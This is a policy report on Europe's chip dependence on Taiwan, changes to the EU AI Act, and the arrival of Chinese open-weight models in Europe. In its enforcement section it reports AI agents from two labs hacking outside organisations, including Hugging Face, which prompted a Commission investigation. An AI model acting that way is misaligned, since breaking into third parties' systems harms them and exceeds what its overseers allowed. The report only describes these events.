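The factory is to make 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre chips. ESMC expects it to reach full capacity by 2029, when it could process 480,000 wafers a year. Most of the chips will go into cars, industrial machines and communications equipment, where reliability and price matter more than having the smallest transistors.

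AI developers need much newer generations. In 2017 Nvidia's best AI chip, the V100, came from a 12-nanometre TSMC process, the most advanced generation planned for Dresden. It had 21 billion transistors. The H100 of 2022, made with TSMC's 4-nanometre process, has 80 billion on a chip of almost exactly the same size. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, an H100 does about eight times as many calculations a second as a V100 and uses a little over twice the power. A data centre with V100s would therefore need about eight times as many chips and more than three times as much electricity for the same work. Part of the improvement came from better design, but Nvidia could not have used that design with the older process. Nvidia has since moved on to 3 nanometres.

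Packaging is a second obstacle. An AI processor needs very fast memory beside it, and TSMC combines the two in a process called CoWoS. The Dresden plant will only print and etch the wafers, which is an earlier stage. South Korea makes most of the memory, as Insisa (2026) notes in *Beyond the European Chips Act*.

The builders celebrated the completion of the factory's main structure on 14 September 2026, and ESMC's president said the project was on time and within budget (Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026)). The production machines will arrive in the second half of 2027, according to a correction in dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026). In April, Duchâtel still expected them in 2026, but also cited Taiwanese reports of a delay of about a year as TSMC gave priority to its American factories. "On time" therefore seems to refer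 to a revised timetable. TSMC repeated on 27 November that work was on schedule, and a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *德國廠2027年底投產？*, puts the start of production at the end of 2027, so output that year can only be small.

TSMC's Dresden plant will make European carmakers less dependent on factories in Asia, but it will not supply AI chips, and TSMC has announced no plans to make them in Europe.

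### How people in the industry rate the danger

*The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* (Teer, 2026), published in July 2026, compared a conflict over Taiwan with other threats to Europe's chip supply. In the survey, 55 people scored 20 risks for the period to late 2031, from 0 (not threatening) to 10 (extremely threatening). Each risk received one score for the supply of chips and another for the competitiveness of Europe's chip industry.

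| Risk | Supply, all 55 | Supply, 11 policymakers | Competitiveness, all 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait conflict | 8.20 | 8.36 | 6.05 |
| Foreign export controls on materials | 7.96 | 9.00 | 7.02 |
| Foreign export controls on chip technology and equipment | 7.47 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Foreign export controls on older chips | 7.15 | 7.18 | 4.75 |
| NATO–Russia conflict | 4.89 | 3.18 | 3.75 |

A Taiwan Strait conflict had the highest supply score of all 20 risks, but it was only 0.24 points ahead of export controls on materials. That gap would have disappeared if 13 of the 55 respondents had each scored Taiwan one point lower. The 11 policymakers ranked export controls on materials first, probably because China had already restricted materials while a war over Taiwan remained hypothetical.

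The sample also limits what the scores can show. The organisers invited 237 people from their own network, and only 55 (23.2%) answered. People who worry about geopolitics may have been more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 38 came from the chip sector, so the averages mostly reflect the views of companies and research institutes that make chips or the tools for them. Only two worked in companies that mainly buy chips, though such companies, carmakers for example, may be the first affected by a shortage.

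The organisers wanted each score to combine an event's likelihood with the harm it would do, but they did not tell respondents to consider both. One respondent may have given Taiwan a 9 because war seemed likely, and another because war seemed unlikely but ruinous. The score of 8.20 is therefore not a probability. The survey is good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how likely a conflict is.

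### What a war would cost

The newest estimates for Europe come from Bloomberg Economics, as reported in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). In the worst case, a war between the United States and China, the EU would lose about $2 trillion in the first year, roughly a tenth of its output.

| Economy | Loss of output in the first year |
|---|---|
| Germany | about 14% |
| Italy | 8.8% |
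| Spain | 7% |
| United States and China | about 7% each |
| France | 6.5% |
| World | more than 8% |

Germany would suffer most because its manufacturers rely on both Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths. The estimate covers far more than lost chips because it assumes a war in which Europe also loses much of its trade with China.

A blockade without a war would cost less. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about 10% of world output in the first year, and a blockade about 5%. If the same ratio held for Europe now, a blockade would cost the EU around $1 trillion. This figure is rough because the losses could fall on different countries in the two cases.

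In 2024 the EU bought about €43 billion of goods directly from Taiwan, out of total trade of €71.9 billion, and ran a deficit of about €15 billion. Chips and components made up 23% of those purchases, or about €10 billion. The estimated loss from a war is more than a hundred times as large, partly because many Taiwanese chips reach Europe inside servers, phones and other products from elsewhere, and partly because the estimate includes lost trade with China. The rest of the difference comes from the damage one missing part can do. Ferenczy, Fang and Tozzi's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* gives the example of a ten-cent diode whose absence can stop production of a €60,000 car.

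The results therefore depend heavily on how easily companies could find or design substitutes, and nobody has seen a shock of this size to the chip supply. The figures are best read as a rough guide to scale. They also leave out the period after the first year, when some companies would have adapted and others closed.

### What a blockade would stop first

In a blockade, China would use ships and aircraft to stop goods from entering or leaving Taiwan. In a quarantine, a milder form, its coast guard might inspect or turn back only some ships. The sequence below assumes a full blockade lasting several months.

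Supplies of new AI hardware would stop first. Demand for the best processors exceeds supply, so few customers hold large stocks of them. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, and its chip factories need constant power, so production could fail even if some aircraft could still carry chips out. In Europe, builders would have to leave new data halls empty or half full, including those of the EU's planned public "gigafactories".

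If chip exports from Taiwan stopped, AI services would keep running. A processor already in a data centre needs electricity, cooling and an occasional spare part, but no regular deliveries from Taiwan. Europeans could still use models hosted in Europe or the United States and run open-weight models on their own machines. Computing power would probably become more expensive as demand grew and supply did not. Developers planning to train larger models would have to wait or take capacity from customers.

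The shortage would affect factories as their stocks ran down, some within weeks. Replacing an approved supplier of car chips commonly takes 12 to 24 months of testing, according to Ferenczy and colleagues, so a carmaker could not quickly switch suppliers. Leonard lists medical devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps among the goods that would run short worldwide.

European factories could keep making older chips during a blockade, but many of these chips go to Asia for packaging before they can be used. Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, plans to build a packaging plant in France with the French companies Thales and Radiall. The plant is meant to produce more than 100 million units a year by 2031, mainly for defence, space, cars and telecommunications. Until then, Europe would have little packaging capacity of its own in a blockade.

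The damage would spread to chip factories outside Taiwan. Those with EUV machines could have trouble getting mirrors serviced while ASML's site at Linkou was cut off. TSMC's factories in Arizona would keep working if they had enough spare parts and materials, but Europe might get few of their chips.

In a table-top exercise, in which participants act out a crisis, EU officials learned that a halving of Taiwan's chip exports could leave Europe with no Taiwanese chips. The Europeans thought their economies would cope until the participants representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan relies on it for military support.

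### American signals and European planning

European governments had long assumed that the United States would deter China from attacking Taiwan, but in 2026 they became less sure. Donald Trump suggested that he might discuss arms sales to Taiwan with Xi Jinping, which alarmed officials in Taipei and Brussels. The war against Iran also used up a large part of America's weapons stocks. US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth says that policy on Taiwan has not changed, but Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told Leonard that deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years".

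Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi said the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). According to China, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes that this is the long-standing American position. In September, Chinese officials had pressed the United States to go further and say it opposes independence. Trump apparently did not do so, so the meeting brought no formal change.

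European officials worry more about small steps that nobody answers than about a sudden invasion. On 17 January 2026, a Chinese military drone flew for a few minutes through Taiwanese airspace over Pratas, an island in the South China Sea. EU officials had rehearsed this kind of incursion three years earlier but had no response ready. Later exercises have covered a full blockade and Chinese inspections of ships flying EU flags. *Navigating a Two-Theater Contingency* (Jerzewski, September 2026) draws lessons from an exercise on crises in two regions.

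Europe might have only hours to respond to a major escalation, and its procedures are too slow for that. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, routinely vetoes discussion of Taiwan because it fears setting a precedent for its own territorial dispute with Turkey. Groups of like-minded governments therefore meet discreetly without the others. They can prepare plans, but EU sanctions on China would still need the consent of all 27 member states.

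### Whether to move closer to Taiwan

Ferenczy and her co-authors want the EU to sign a formal chip partnership with Taiwan that covers older chips as well as TSMC's most advanced ones. Taiwanese companies helped European carmakers during the Covid-19 shortage, then lost the business when cheaper Chinese supplies returned. They argue that these companies will reserve capacity only for customers who sign long contracts and share the risk. Two of the three work for a think tank in Taipei, and the plan would benefit Taiwanese firms. It would also help Europe if China stopped exporting its own chips. If China blockaded Taiwan, however, the plan would make matters worse, because Europe would depend on Taiwan for more of its car chips.

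Duchâtel also favours closer ties but expects less from them. He thinks member states should coordinate instead of competing for Taiwanese investment, and suggests posting a European Commission technology official in Taipei. In his view, cheaper energy, available land, skilled workers and faster administration would do more than subsidies to keep TSMC in Europe. None of this would require changing the One China policy.

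Other governments and officials put more weight on trade with China, and some in the Commission and in national capitals see cooperation with Taiwan as a serious risk to it. Denis Redonnet, the EU's top trade enforcer, warned in July 2026 against drifting either into more dependence or into an unnecessary trade war with China (The Korea Times' *Can Europe win trade war with China?* (2026)). Caution is reasonable, since China punished Lithuania over the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius and Lithuania gained little from using that name. But avoiding Chinese anger does not secure chips in a crisis, and a government that has put off all planning would have to improvise.

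A third approach is to depend less on both. The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors considered the target unrealistic, and the Commission has dropped it from its proposed successor to the Act. Self-sufficiency would be hard to achieve. Insisa points out that a new factory for logic chips would still leave Europe reliant on South Korean memory, American designs and Chinese raw materials.

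Joris Teer, who co-wrote the risk survey, thinks Europe's "only viable path" is to build on existing strengths such as ASML, according to The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026). That would give Europe bargaining power but no chips of its own. Buying more from TSMC's Arizona factories would reduce the danger from a blockade of Taiwan but increase dependence on Washington. The EU accepted some of that dependence in 2026 when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip pact that France criticised as technological colonisation.

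A contract with Taiwan helps against Chinese export bans, while factories in Europe, Japan or the United States help against a blockade of Taiwan. Europe can afford some of both for car chips, and the plant in Dresden is a start. For AI chips it will have no domestic source this decade, so its practical choices are to agree in advance with Washington and Taipei on how to share supplies in a crisis, or to stockpile processors that lose value every year.

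### Whether chips deter an attack

Many people in Taiwan speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the chip industry protects the island. According to this argument, China would lose chips it needs if it attacked, and the United States and others would defend Taiwan because they need the chips too.

Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at *V* and thinks an attack would succeed with probability *p*. By attacking, it would lose *M* in military and political terms and *L* in chips and related trade. Beijing gains from attacking only if *pV* is greater than *M* + *L*. The silicon shield is supposed to raise *L* and, by making American intervention more likely, to lower *p*.

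With invented values of *V* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *M* = 40 and *L* = 20, the attacker expects to gain 50 and lose 60, so an attack is not worthwhile. If *L* falls to 5, the expected loss drops to 45 and an attack becomes worthwhile. It is also worthwhile if *V* is 200 and *L* stays at 20, because the expected gain rises to 100. The shield therefore deters an attack only when the decision is close, and fails against a leader who cares enough about unification.

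Both parts of the shield seem to be weakening. American export controls already deny China the best chips, so it has less to lose than before, though China and Hong Kong still took 26.6% of Taiwan's exports in 2025. American dependence should also fall, because Arizona may make about 30% of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. This creates a dilemma for Taiwan, since investing in American plants pleases Washington but may give the United States less reason to defend the island.

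Dependence could deter Europe from responding to a war rather than deter China from starting one. By Bloomberg's estimates, a war would cost Germany about twice as large a share of its output as it would cost China. A German government facing that loss might hesitate to impose sanctions, and Beijing could count on that. There is a partial precedent in Russia, which sold Europe large amounts of gas but still invaded Ukraine in 2022, and European governments found it hard to give up the gas.

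Defenders of the shield can reply that losing about 7% of output would hurt China severely, and that peace has held so far. Leonard found no sign that Xi plans to invade soon. Xi met the leader of Taiwan's main opposition party in April 2026, which suggests that he prefers political influence, and his purge of top generals has raised doubts about whether his army is ready. These facts fit the shield argument, but they fit a purely military or political explanation just as well. Chips are probably one of China's reasons for caution, but not enough on their own.

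If China captured TSMC's factories intact, it would still need ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep the EUV machines working, as well as European gases and chemicals. The Dutch, French and German governments could cut these off, so China could not expect to gain a working chip industry by force. That removes one possible reason to attack, but it does not protect Taiwan if Beijing wants the island for other reasons.

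## How competition changed Europe's AI rules and plans, 2023 to 2026

No European company sells AI chips that rival Nvidia's best, but the EU can set conditions for selling AI in a market of 450 million people, as it did in the AI Act of 2024. Companies and some governments had warned that strict rules would leave the field to American and Chinese rivals. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties, and in November its leaders held their first long discussion of how Europe should compete.

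### The dispute over general-purpose models in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs in a medical device, would face requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The draft assumed that one company would build each system for a particular purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Lawmakers, especially in Parliament, then added duties for the developers of such models, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper by the law professor Pierre Larouche for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

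In June 2023 more than 150 executives from European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version of the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating general-purpose models only through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had lobbied against binding rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

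Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, about a month's work for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Below that level, developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, a concession that helped Mistral.

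A few days after the deal, President Macron still complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. He said that Britain would have no such rules and that all of Europe was far behind the Chinese and the Americans. China was part of the argument in 2023, although the companies Mistral hoped to catch up with were mainly American.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor.

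The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. Suppose a company sells software that finds vehicles in drone video. If it sells the software only for military use, the Act does not apply. If a police force later uses the software to look for suspects, the Act covers that use, and the police force must make the software comply. If the company markets the software for both purposes, the software must comply from the start.

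The main legal reason the AI Act excludes military uses is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion weakens the claim that the Act handicaps Europe against Russia or China in military AI. A European drone maker's own weapons software is exempt, though the rules could affect the company indirectly if it relied on a civilian model whose developer had to follow them.

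The Act also excludes research and most testing of products before they reach the market. In October 2026 the Commission and some lawyers disagreed about that exclusion.

### From the Draghi report to a delay

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations set to apply in stages. Five weeks later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He estimated that the EU needed €750 to 800 billion of extra investment a year, and he counted the AI Act among the rules that burden young technology companies. CERRE reads the report as a call to roll the Act back. Draghi compared Europe with China and the United States, but the American lead stood out in AI, since the United States had produced about 70% of foundation models since 2017.

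National leaders took up Draghi's message that November in Budapest, where their declaration called for a "simplification revolution". The Council later cited the declaration and Draghi's report as background to its changes to the AI Act, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the EU was to add €50 billion. The plan set aside €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres for training and running advanced models. At the same summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned European governments against excessive regulation.

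Calls for a pause grew during 2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for one in June because the technical standards were not ready. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, citing global competition. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period. In September Draghi recommended delaying the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. But on 19 November the Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed a delay.

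Parliament and the Council agreed on a final version on 7 May 2026. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

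| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

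For some products the delay amounts to an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

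Other changes loosened the rules permanently. Industrial machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, though the Commission can write AI requirements into the separate law on machinery. Mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had. The Act now defines "safety component" more narrowly, so fewer AI features in products count as high-risk.

Lawmakers tightened the Act in a few places. From 2 December 2026, they banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also restored a requirement, which the Commission had proposed to drop, that companies register systems in sensitive areas even when they consider them low-risk (Council of the EU).

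The duties on general-purpose models did not change. They have applied since August 2025, and the older bans have applied since February 2025. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that most transparency duties also kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

### The first enforcement requests

On that day the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

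The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August 2026. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on 26 August.

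In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. According to Borak, the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

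Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The agents' targets included Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A court may have to decide whether the Act applies, because some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market and not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during tests, but does once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

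The AI Office may also lack the staff for such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would create work for 53 more people at the office, 15 of whom it could move from other posts.

### Whether competition with China loosened the rules

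The regulation's opening recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities, which together made compliance costlier than expected. The Commission's memorandum gives much the same account, and also cites competitiveness and the aim of making the EU a "global leader in AI". Neither explanation mentions China, and the memorandum names no other rival.

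Standards matter because the Act describes the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, such as using training data of suitable quality. A standard turns these duties into specific checks, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. Without one, each company must work out how to prove compliance, and a regulator may reject its proof. The European standards bodies were unlikely to finish before late 2026, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The official explanation for the long delays is credible because they apply to the part of the Act that depends most on these standards.

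Late standards do not fully explain the changes, however. The Commission could have written its own temporary specifications, but the EU chose to wait for the standards. Nor do late standards explain why the EU took machinery out of the Act or extended relief to mid-sized companies. Those changes match European industry's complaints about costs. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, which is little compared with what Europe says it needs to invest. It did no new impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical.

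American pressure on the EU is well documented, but its effect on the Omnibus is harder to show. After Vance's speech, President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Shortly before the Commission's proposal, the Financial Times reported that officials had discussed changes to the Act with his administration. American companies gain from the delay because they also sell high-risk systems. But Washington and the largest American companies had objected most to the EU's rules for big platforms and model developers. The Omnibus left the duties on model developers alone, and even gave the AI Office direct supervision of many products that these companies build on their own models. If American pressure was the main cause of the changes, it did little about the rules these companies most opposed.

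The same test gives reason to doubt that China was the main cause. A government that feared Chinese models above all would have wanted to free Mistral from its duties, but those duties have not changed. Chinese companies that sell in the EU also benefit from every delay. The Act puts European developers at a disadvantage only because they depend more on their home market than foreign rivals do.

Chinese developers also have to follow rules. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, AI-made fakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, more than a year before the EU's marking duty applied to systems already on sale.

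Fear of falling behind, mainly behind the United States, had made the Act unpopular among many governments and companies, so when the standards were late, a delay was the easy choice. CERRE reads the Omnibus as an "unmistakable" political message that the EU now gives innovation more weight relative to preventing harm. There is only weak evidence that rivalry with China in particular loosened the rules.

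### The choice discussed in Dublin

On 13 November 2026 the EU's 27 national leaders met in Dublin for an informal summit, where nobody expected major decisions. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico, said the leaders faced a choice between building frontier models to compete with the United States and China, and concentrating on regulating AI and helping European companies use it.

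Mensch told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent it needed to lead, and lacked only speed, funding and close coordination between governments, according to Boursorama (2026). Macron agreed and wanted European customers to give European technology companies their first big contracts. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, said she hated "the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race" (Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*).

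Mensch has an obvious interest in this advice, since Mistral would receive much of the money and many of the contracts, but he could still be right about dependence. An accidental Microsoft outage disrupted EU institutions on the day before the summit and the day itself, showing how much the institutions rely on one American supplier.

Funding is the main difficulty. By November the gigafactory plan had grown from four or five sites to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion in public and private money. If each site holds 100,000 advanced processors, as CEPS expects, the plan allows about €43,000 per processor. That has to cover the building, cooling and networks as well as the processor itself, which can cost tens of thousands of euros. Governments are also still arguing over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which has delayed the project, according to Arab 48's *قمة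 أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026).

Von der Leyen's estimate of at least €500 billion covers "technological sovereignty" as a whole over several years, and Europe has not secured most of that money. Four American companies planned to spend at least as much in 2026 alone. According to Infocom (2026), the European Council admitted in its note for the meeting that investors from outside the EU often step in when European ones cannot finance large, risky projects. Europe could therefore end up depending on foreign owners instead of foreign models.

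Sceptics doubt that the goal is worth the cost. CERRE considers a quest for AI supremacy "probably futile" for Europe and thinks AI will be worth more to it as an input for the rest of the economy. It also doubts that any EU authority could direct the effort the way the Chinese government does. Von der Leyen herself stressed industrial AI, where European manufacturers have data and expertise that American laboratories lack. Most EU businesses were not yet using AI in 2025. She said that 37% were, and 66% in Finland, according to The Brussels Times, while Eurostat's survey of firms with at least ten employees found only 20% across the EU. Her figures probably come from a different survey.

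The two aims overlap because a gigafactory can both train a frontier model and run existing models for hospitals and carmakers, which makes it useful even if Mistral never catches up. They conflict more over scarce money and processors. A large training run can occupy a whole site for months while other customers wait.

Hinton put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20%, and warned that it could outgrow people's ability to control it. His figure is a personal judgement, and there is no established way to calculate such a risk. The risk could be a reason for Europe not to build advanced models, so as not to add another competitor, though in the 2013 race model a distant third team does not change the leader's caution. It could also be a reason to build them, so that Europe understands them and has a say in how others make them safe.

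The leaders did not choose. Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU system to respond to serious AI incidents, and António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said experience with the AI Act could help the EU shape international standards. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were "much more important things", and the conversation soon turned to peace talks on Ukraine. Leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, in Belgium.

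### State control, private power and the middle powers

To compare the options, CERRE charts governments by how much control the state is both willing and able to exert over AI, and by how far power over AI lies with a few private companies.

| | Power concentrated in a few companies | Power spread among many companies, or subordinate to the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state control** | The AI Act taken alone | China, and increasingly the United States |
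| **Weaker state control** | The present situation as many governments see it | CERRE's goal for Europe |

The AI Act is based on the assumption that a few large companies will dominate, and it is meant to restrain them. Europe's competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that limits how the largest platforms can treat rivals and customers, instead make it harder for those companies to keep their power. CERRE wants the EU to use both kinds of law together and to move towards moderate state control over a varied, competitive industry. Its main reason is that if one government or a handful of companies directs the technology, a single wrong choice can commit everyone to an approach that fails.

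It advises the EU to form a "countermodel" with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore instead of imitating China or the United States. These countries have similar aims but little leverage over foreign AI companies. The EU would bring its large market and competition law, and the partners would keep trade in AI open among themselves and share the cost of depending less on China and the United States. A joint approach would also give European rules more influence abroad, now that Washington no longer supports them.

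The chart is weakest in its right-hand column, which combines two different situations. China belongs there because its companies, even the very large ones, obey the state. CERRE argues that the United States is moving there because the Trump administration treats companies as tools in a national race. Yet a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and it is far from clear that they take orders from the US government. If they do not, the United States belongs on the left, and Europe faces powerful companies as well as a powerful state.

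Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project. The advice to apply the AI Act less uniformly across industries could suit them, but stronger competition enforcement would not.

The plan also depends on AI becoming a cheap, widely available product. CERRE thinks this is plausible but admits that scale could keep a few companies ahead. In that case, an alliance of countries without frontier developers would still have to buy its best models from outside. Open-weight models would help, since no supplier can withdraw a downloaded copy. CERRE wants Europe to promote them, but finds Chinese models "perhaps too prevalent" among those now available.

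## Chinese AI models reach Europe, 2025 and 2026

Chinese open-weight models, which CERRE finds too prevalent, became a European concern on 20 January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later, according to Stanford HAI, Nvidia had the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

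R1's licence mattered more to European companies than Nvidia's share price, because it let anyone download the model for free, change it and sell products built on it. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes in the format DeepSeek released. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer could run the whole model in its own building. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which fits on a laptop.

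Chinese models were also cheap to use over the internet. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. The gap is still wide. *Deepseek* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment, gives prices per million tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, $15 for Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $870, $15,000 or $50,000. The saving is smaller if the cheaper model needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task.

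### Whose computer runs the model

The risks of a Chinese model depend on where it runs. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A company that downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights on a European machine |
|---|---|---|
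| Chinese authorities obtain users' data | Yes | No, unless other software on the machine leaks it |
| DeepSeek changes or ends the service | Yes | No, but new versions may stop coming |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes, from training and from a filter on the website | Yes, from training |
| Unsafe code, or help for criminals | Yes | Yes, and the company must add its own safeguards |

Many companies rent the model from an American or European cloud provider, so their data goes to that provider instead of to China.

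Users of the online service risked data leaks as well as espionage. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Running the model locally avoids that problem, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, stresses that a local model still needs testing, access controls and oversight. These safeguards matter most when a company lets the model act as an agent that reads email or runs programs, because a manipulated model can then do damage without any contact with China.

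### The data-protection cases

Italy acted first. On 30 January 2025 its data-protection authority, the Garante (2025), ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In a commentary, Romano lists the authority's grounds: the privacy policy fell short of EU law, DeepSeek stored the data in China, and it had appointed no representative in the EU.

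DeepSeek's lack of a European office made it easier for Italy to act. A company with an EU headquarters normally answers to the data protection authority in the country where that headquarters is located, which is why Ireland handles most cases against American technology companies. Euroconsumers (2025), a consumer group that reported DeepSeek to the Garante, argued that this rule could not apply to a company with no EU establishment, so the Garante had jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, every other national authority could open its own case.

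Decisions against DeepSeek are also harder to enforce because it has no European subsidiaries. When Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly for sending Europeans' data to China, TikTok had European subsidiaries that could be made to pay. On 27 June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) therefore notified Apple and Google that the DeepSeek app was illegal content because it unlawfully transferred personal data to China. The two companies had to review the notice promptly, but they could decide whether to block the app in Germany.

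Authorities in France and Ireland also sent DeepSeek questions, and the EU's national regulators widened their joint ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The taskforce exchanges information and leaves decisions to national authorities. By January 2026 the early efforts to ban DeepSeek had "mostly fizzled out", according to *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*, an Economist editorial in Hindustan Times. DeepSeek had become more cooperative by then, at least on consumer law. That month Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

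### Government devices and the AI Act

Some governments banned DeepSeek from their own offices. The Czech government did so in July 2025, after its cybersecurity agency warned that data could reach the Chinese state. The warning covered DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface, but not open models that run locally with no connection to the company's servers. Belgium barred federal officials from using DeepSeek starting in December 2025.

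The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the model is openly licensed and poses no systemic risk. R1 probably qualifies for that exemption. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per active parameter per token of training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

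6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

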